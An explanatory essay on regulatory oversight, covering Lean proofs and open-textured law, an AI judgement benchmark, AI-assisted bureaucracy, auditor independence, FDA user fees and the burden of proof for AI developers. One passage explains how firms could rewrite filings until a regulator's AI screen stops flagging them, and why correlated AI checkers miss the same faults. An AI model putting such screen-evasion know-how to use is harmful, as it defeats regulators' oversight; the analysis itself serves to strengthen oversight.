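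People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A Lean certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an example in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). After an AI system proved the conjecture, a problem in quantum computing, human experts worked through the proof until they understood it, even though it had a certificate.

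Most law has nothing like Lean because its words do not have complete definitions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture", and his best-known example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's toy car. Logic cannot settle that from the word "vehicle" alone, so a judge has to consider what the rule is for.

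The park could instead ban anything with a motor and more than two wheels. A computer could apply that definition perfectly, but the rule would keep out electric wheelchairs and let in motorcycles. More careful drafting would fix those two mistakes but probably leave others. Legislators keep phrases such as "unreasonable risk" in law partly because they cannot list every risk in advance and would rather let someone decide later, when the facts are known.

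### Can AI judge as well as an expert?

An AI model can apply a phrase like "unreasonable risk" to a case and give its reasons, but someone still has to decide whether the reasons are good. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar kind of judgement by asking AI models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

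Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55. Someone guessing at random would get at least that many right about one time in 25, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models can judge proposals at all, and stronger evidence that they are worse at it than people. Newer models have not closed the gap with people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

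AI may do better at deciding whether to license a bank or a drug, where an overseer can draw on many past decisions, than at choosing between research ideas. But an agency would need to test it on its own cases, and could not assume that a model good at finding statutes or proving theorems was also good at licensing decisions. Even people's estimated score on the research ideas was well short of 100%, so such a test measures agreement with experts who sometimes disagree with one another.

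### Clearer reasons or better excuses?

Even if officials continue to make the judgements themselves, AI might help others check them. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that AI could make bureaucracy easier to scrutinise. He describes bureaucracy as a system by which society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale, and thinks AI could improve all four.

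Broughel replied that this mistakes the reasons an agency publishes for the reasons it acted on. Officials often make a decision elsewhere and then write a formal justification. If their incentives stay the same, AI will help them write a more convincing one, and government will be busier without improving. The US Department of Transportation's plan to use AI to draft rules and their explanations is the kind of project that would worry him.

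However, formal procedures can affect the content of rules. Broughel himself cites a GAO survey of 52 federal offices, almost all of which said public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules.

Caputo answered that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly. He agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. The remaining disagreement is about whether better tools for outsiders could create those incentives or the reforms have to come first.

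Outsiders already have one such tool in STARA, which Surani and colleagues used to identify 1,119 reports that a 2022 law requires federal agencies to publish. Only 42 were on the official website. The researchers searched elsewhere online for 55 of the missing reports and found 12. This supports Caputo, because nobody could have measured how often agencies ignored these duties without a full list of them.

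But it is much easier to check whether a report exists than to find out why an official chose one rule over another. AI can compare an agency's stated reasons with the evidence and with its past decisions. This would expose some false justifications, but not one that fits the record and played no part in the decision. Outsiders also need a reason to look. A former member of Congress admitted that he didn't generally read many of the reports Congress had demanded.

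### When both sides use the same model

A firm may use AI to check a filing before submitting it, and the regulator may use AI to check it again. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both checks, but if both sides use the same model and it misses the same faults each time, 10% do.

If each of two models misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the faults, compared with 1% if their misses were unrelated. A regulator might not notice, because it could take the models' agreement as confirmation.

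A firm with access to the regulator's model could also rewrite a filing until the model stopped flagging it. This does no harm if the model correctly applies an executable rule to true facts, because any filing that passes must comply with the rule. But a statistical screen detects only signs of a fault, so a firm might remove those signs without fixing the fault.

The regulator could find out by reading some of the filings that its screen had passed, but it would have to read many of them when faults are rare. In the example of 100,000 filings, 94,150 pass the screen and 100 of those are faulty, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one faulty filing. If the screen caught only half as many faults, the sample would contain about six, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to measure the decline precisely.

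A second checker helps an overseer more if it makes different mistakes from the first. The Labor Department's lawyers overlooked 135 provisions that STARA found, and STARA missed 69 that the lawyers had recorded. A team that used both and checked every disagreement would have produced a better survey than either did alone.

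## Which institutional arrangements keep the gap small?

The best-tested remedy for weak oversight is to change who chooses and pays the auditors. In a randomised trial in India, this cut false reports by about 80%. Reasonable evidence also supports having the people who will apply a rule help write it, and charging companies fees to fund reviewers. Capping the number of rules is popular with governments but has much less evidence behind it.

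### Connecting rule-writers with the people who apply the rules

A ministry that writes a rule often leaves another body to carry it out and pay for it. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues use the term "vertical policy-process integration" for how closely the policymakers and implementers are connected. Integration is top-down when policymakers answer for implementation failures, pay the costs or organise the work. It is bottom-up when implementers influence new policies, which requires that they can agree on a common position, that ministries consult them, and that someone evaluates policies before and after adoption.

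The researchers gave each of these six features a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a fully integrated policy area would score 6. They estimated how the burden-capacity gap, their ratio of policies to administrative capacity, varied with the total score in 21 democracies. The expected gap fell from 1.6 at the lowest score to 0.10 at the highest in social policy, and from 0.10 to −0.40 in environmental policy. For a country with average capacity, the environmental change is equivalent to having about 29 fewer of the 650 possible policies.

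In social policy, more integrated countries had fewer policies and more capacity. In environmental policy, they mainly had more capacity, perhaps because international commitments make it harder for governments to adopt fewer policies. The bottom-up features had a somewhat stronger effect than the top-down ones, which is encouraging because a government can start consulting its implementers without a dispute over who pays.

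Well-run countries may consult more and also cope better for other reasons. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for general state capacity, but the scores depend on expert judgement. For example, US social policy gets the top score for paying implementation costs because of a 1995 law on unfunded mandates. But the law mostly requires cost estimates and lets legislators raise an objection that Congress can override by vote.

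Denmark has some of the narrowest gaps. Knill and colleagues report that formal procedures at its Environmental Protection Agency require policymakers to assess whether a new environmental rule is feasible before they adopt it. In Portugal and Italy, ministries often give agencies new duties without the money or staff to carry them out. Rigid central controls on staffing make the problem worse in Italy, according to Knill and colleagues.

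*Denmark* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2026) describes how Danish agencies negotiate their workload. The central environmental agencies meet often in small groups and quarterly in larger ones, within each agency and with its ministry, to discuss work programmes, budgets and priorities. Managers ask staff whether they are overloaded. If so, the group works out which tasks matter most, and the results go to committees of ministers and senior officials.

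A comparison within Denmark is more convincing than one between countries. The 98 municipalities run both job centres and environmental offices, and both took on more work after a reform in 2007. Under a national rule, the government should compensate municipalities in full for the cost of new laws, but it applies this rule more thoroughly to social policy than to environmental policy. The job centres also have regular contact with a national agency that monitors their results, and they drop almost no duties. The environmental offices have no such contact and compete for what is left in local budgets. One environmental office was supposed to check almost 500 kilometres of river on foot twice a year but checked about five kilometres once a year, roughly 0.5% of the required distance.

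Voters also notice a badly run job centre sooner than a river that nobody inspects, so integration may not explain the whole difference. Consultation mainly helps with a shortage of capacity, by telling ministers how many people a rule will need. It can also reveal a shortage of understanding in advance, if inspectors say they would not know how to judge compliance. For example, someone who would have to apply the EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy could have raised that objection before the Act passed.

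### One in, one out

Under a regulatory offsetting scheme, a government that adds a rule must remove an old one or an equivalent burden. *Regulatory offsetting in advanced democracies* (Steinebach, Hinterleitner and Fernández-i-Marín) identified 18 countries that had adopted such a scheme. Britain's scheme required removing one rule for each new one from 2011, two from 2013 and three from 2015, and ended in 2017. Australia and Denmark have also abandoned theirs. The United States repealed its two-for-one requirement in 2021, but President Trump introduced a ten-for-one requirement in January 2025.

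Most of these schemes do little to limit the work that rules create for public bodies, because they do not count it. All 18 count burdens on business, but only those of Australia, France, Hungary and Italy also count burdens on public bodies. Under the others, a ministry could get credit for abolishing a form that firms fill in, even if inspectors then had to collect the same information.

Knill and colleagues doubt that the schemes even limit the number of rules. Politicians gain support by adopting new rules, and every old rule has beneficiaries who will defend it. A cap leaves both incentives in place. No outside body can punish a ministry that ignores the cap, and the definition of a rule is often vague. Some American agencies got around their scheme by putting more provisions into each rule. The effects are also hard to measure, so no one can prove that a government has broken its promise.

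Direct evidence on the effects is scarce. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Regulatory Offsetting Schemes* (Kosti and Fernández i Marín) describes the schemes' success in curbing the growth of rules as unclear. Germany offers a good test because its scheme, which began in 2015, exempts laws that come from the EU. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the "One-in-One-Out" Rule* (Steinebach and Fernández i Marín) sets out to compare those laws with purely domestic ones before and after 2015. If the scheme works, growth in domestic laws should have slowed after 2015 relative to growth in EU-derived laws.

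Renda (2022) reviewed nine countries and concluded that the schemes helped mainly by making officials more aware of what rules cost and giving them a reason to review old ones regularly. A government might get the same benefit by requiring the reviews directly.

Broader programmes to simplify rules have also disappointed. The OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business* draws on a survey of 35 jurisdictions, 91% of which had launched measures to reduce burdens since 2022. Governments and business groups broadly agreed that earlier efforts had only partly succeeded. Only 23% of the countries had measured the burden they were starting from, and 57% had evaluated at least one of their programmes. The Netherlands, a pioneer in measuring burdens, aimed for a 10% cut by 1998 and 25% by 2002, but had achieved an estimated 7% by 2000.

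The obstacle governments mentioned most often was a lack of staff, time, money and skills, and several had assigned no staff or budget to the task. An overloaded administration struggles to find time for work that would later reduce its load, though AI tools that search for obsolete rules can save some of that time.

### Fees that pay for reviewers

Another approach is to let an oversight institution's capacity grow with its workload. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies that apply to sell new drugs and spend the money on reviewing the applications. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It now usually aims to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

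The GAO found in 2002 that drug review staff had grown by about 77% in the first eight years. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the number of staff mattered more than who paid for them. Fees are therefore useful mainly because they provide a steadier income than annual budgets and bring in more money when applications increase.

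The law also required the FDA to maintain its own spending on drug review, so that fees would add to public money instead of replacing it. The GAO found that this requirement reduced the share of money and staff left for the agency's other work, a side effect that resembles policy triage.

People still disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. Safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference of about one drug. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were later more likely than others to be withdrawn or to need severe warnings. FDA staff challenged the data and found no clear link in their own analysis. A larger study by Carpenter and colleagues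 in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had cost at most about 56,000. The benefit could exceed the harm even if deadlines caused some bad approvals, because most of the benefit came from getting good drugs to patients sooner. Since the deadlines are the part that may be dangerous, a government could adopt the fees without them, or let reviewers extend a deadline for a difficult case.

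Fees deal with a shortage of capacity and can pay for specialists. But an agency that relies on fees depends on the industry that pays them. Congress has to renew US drug fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the terms with drug companies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's regulator.

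The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for the new system. Each of these factories had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

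Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. They knew how to measure pollution, so their false reports did not come from a lack of capacity or understanding. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

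A second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, tested extra capacity instead. Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected some factories, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits went to randomly chosen factories, and inspectors found more extreme polluters when they chose where to go. Better targeting might therefore have made the extra inspections more effective.

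*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire independent auditors. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same reason to please them as Gujarat's auditors had to please the firms they audited. California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, which gives the state some control over who does the checking. A state could go further and assign the auditors itself, but it would also need people who could repeat some of their tests, and few people can do that for an advanced AI model.

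Central appointment also does not create more auditors. Most English councils already have centrally appointed auditors, and their audits were still years late.

### Making the producer prove its case

Until 1962, an American drug company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide from going on sale by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

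The burden of proof determines what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. A patent examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, so less time leads to more weak patents. If a product has to stay off the market until its producer has proved its case, less time leads to delay. Delay can do serious harm, especially to patients waiting for a drug, but it is easy to see, and the companies it hurts have reason to support more funding for reviewers. Drug companies accepted review fees in 1992 partly because slow reviews were costing them sales.

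A government could similarly require AI developers to show, before release, that a system is safe and intelligible. To show that it is intelligible, the developer could state what the system can do, give evidence for each safety claim, and explain what result would prove the claim wrong. The standard could not require someone to explain every calculation in a large model. A reviewer who could not follow the developer's argument would then have a reason to refuse approval. This helps when reviewers lack understanding, because the developer has to make the system easier to judge. The developer may even choose a simpler design, as sellers of derivatives could choose a design that nobody can rig.

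The reviewer still needs considerable skill. Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX met the FAA's rules, but the FAA missed the danger. A producer also chooses which evidence to present, so the reviewer must be able to see unfavourable results, examine some of the raw data and run independent tests. The FDA's statisticians, for example, often reanalyse individual patient data from a company's trials.

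EU chemicals law initially required too little checking. Since 2007, companies have had to submit safety data on the chemicals they make or import, but the EU's chemicals agency originally had to check only 5% of the files. Many files turned out to have gaps, and the EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020.

Producers must also be able to meet the standard of proof. A developer relying on testing alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in a billion uses. For the most dangerous failures, a regulator would have to either accept other evidence, such as proof that the model has no access to the systems it could damage, or keep the product off the market.

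### A new agency, or the law that already exists?

Governments also have to decide whether AI needs its own regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes to new technology. They take the idea from software, where each quick fix makes the next change harder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rewrite the underlying laws and create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

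Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that the industry could do this job alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. They reply that FINRA can function only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency, the SEC, supervises it.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues for relying on law that applies to everyone, such as the rules on contracts, fraud and compensation for harm, which judges can adapt case by case as technology changes. Lawmakers who write special rules early have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies are best placed to influence those rules. Small companies may be unable to comply. The social network Bluesky, for example, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. Agencies also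 find it slow and legally risky to update their rules, so a detailed rule can outlive the technology it was written for. Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law, but wants such changes to be rare, modest and general.

General law keeps the rulebook short, but it moves much of the checking to courts, which already have many more cases from people without lawyers. Courts can help when few people understand a system, because a plaintiff can obtain a company's internal records and pay experts to study them. This happened with Toyota's throttle software, but only after a fatal crash. Compensation is also a weak deterrent if the harm could exceed everything a company owns.

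General law is better suited to harms that are fairly common, can be traced to a cause and are small enough to compensate, such as when a chatbot defrauds its users. For rare and very large harms, someone has to examine the system before it goes into use. A specialist agency could build the knowledge to do that, but it would not start with it. Combining safety, competition and data protection in one new agency would also give it a heavy workload from the start. Congress could follow Danish practice and work out how many people each duty needs before assigning it.
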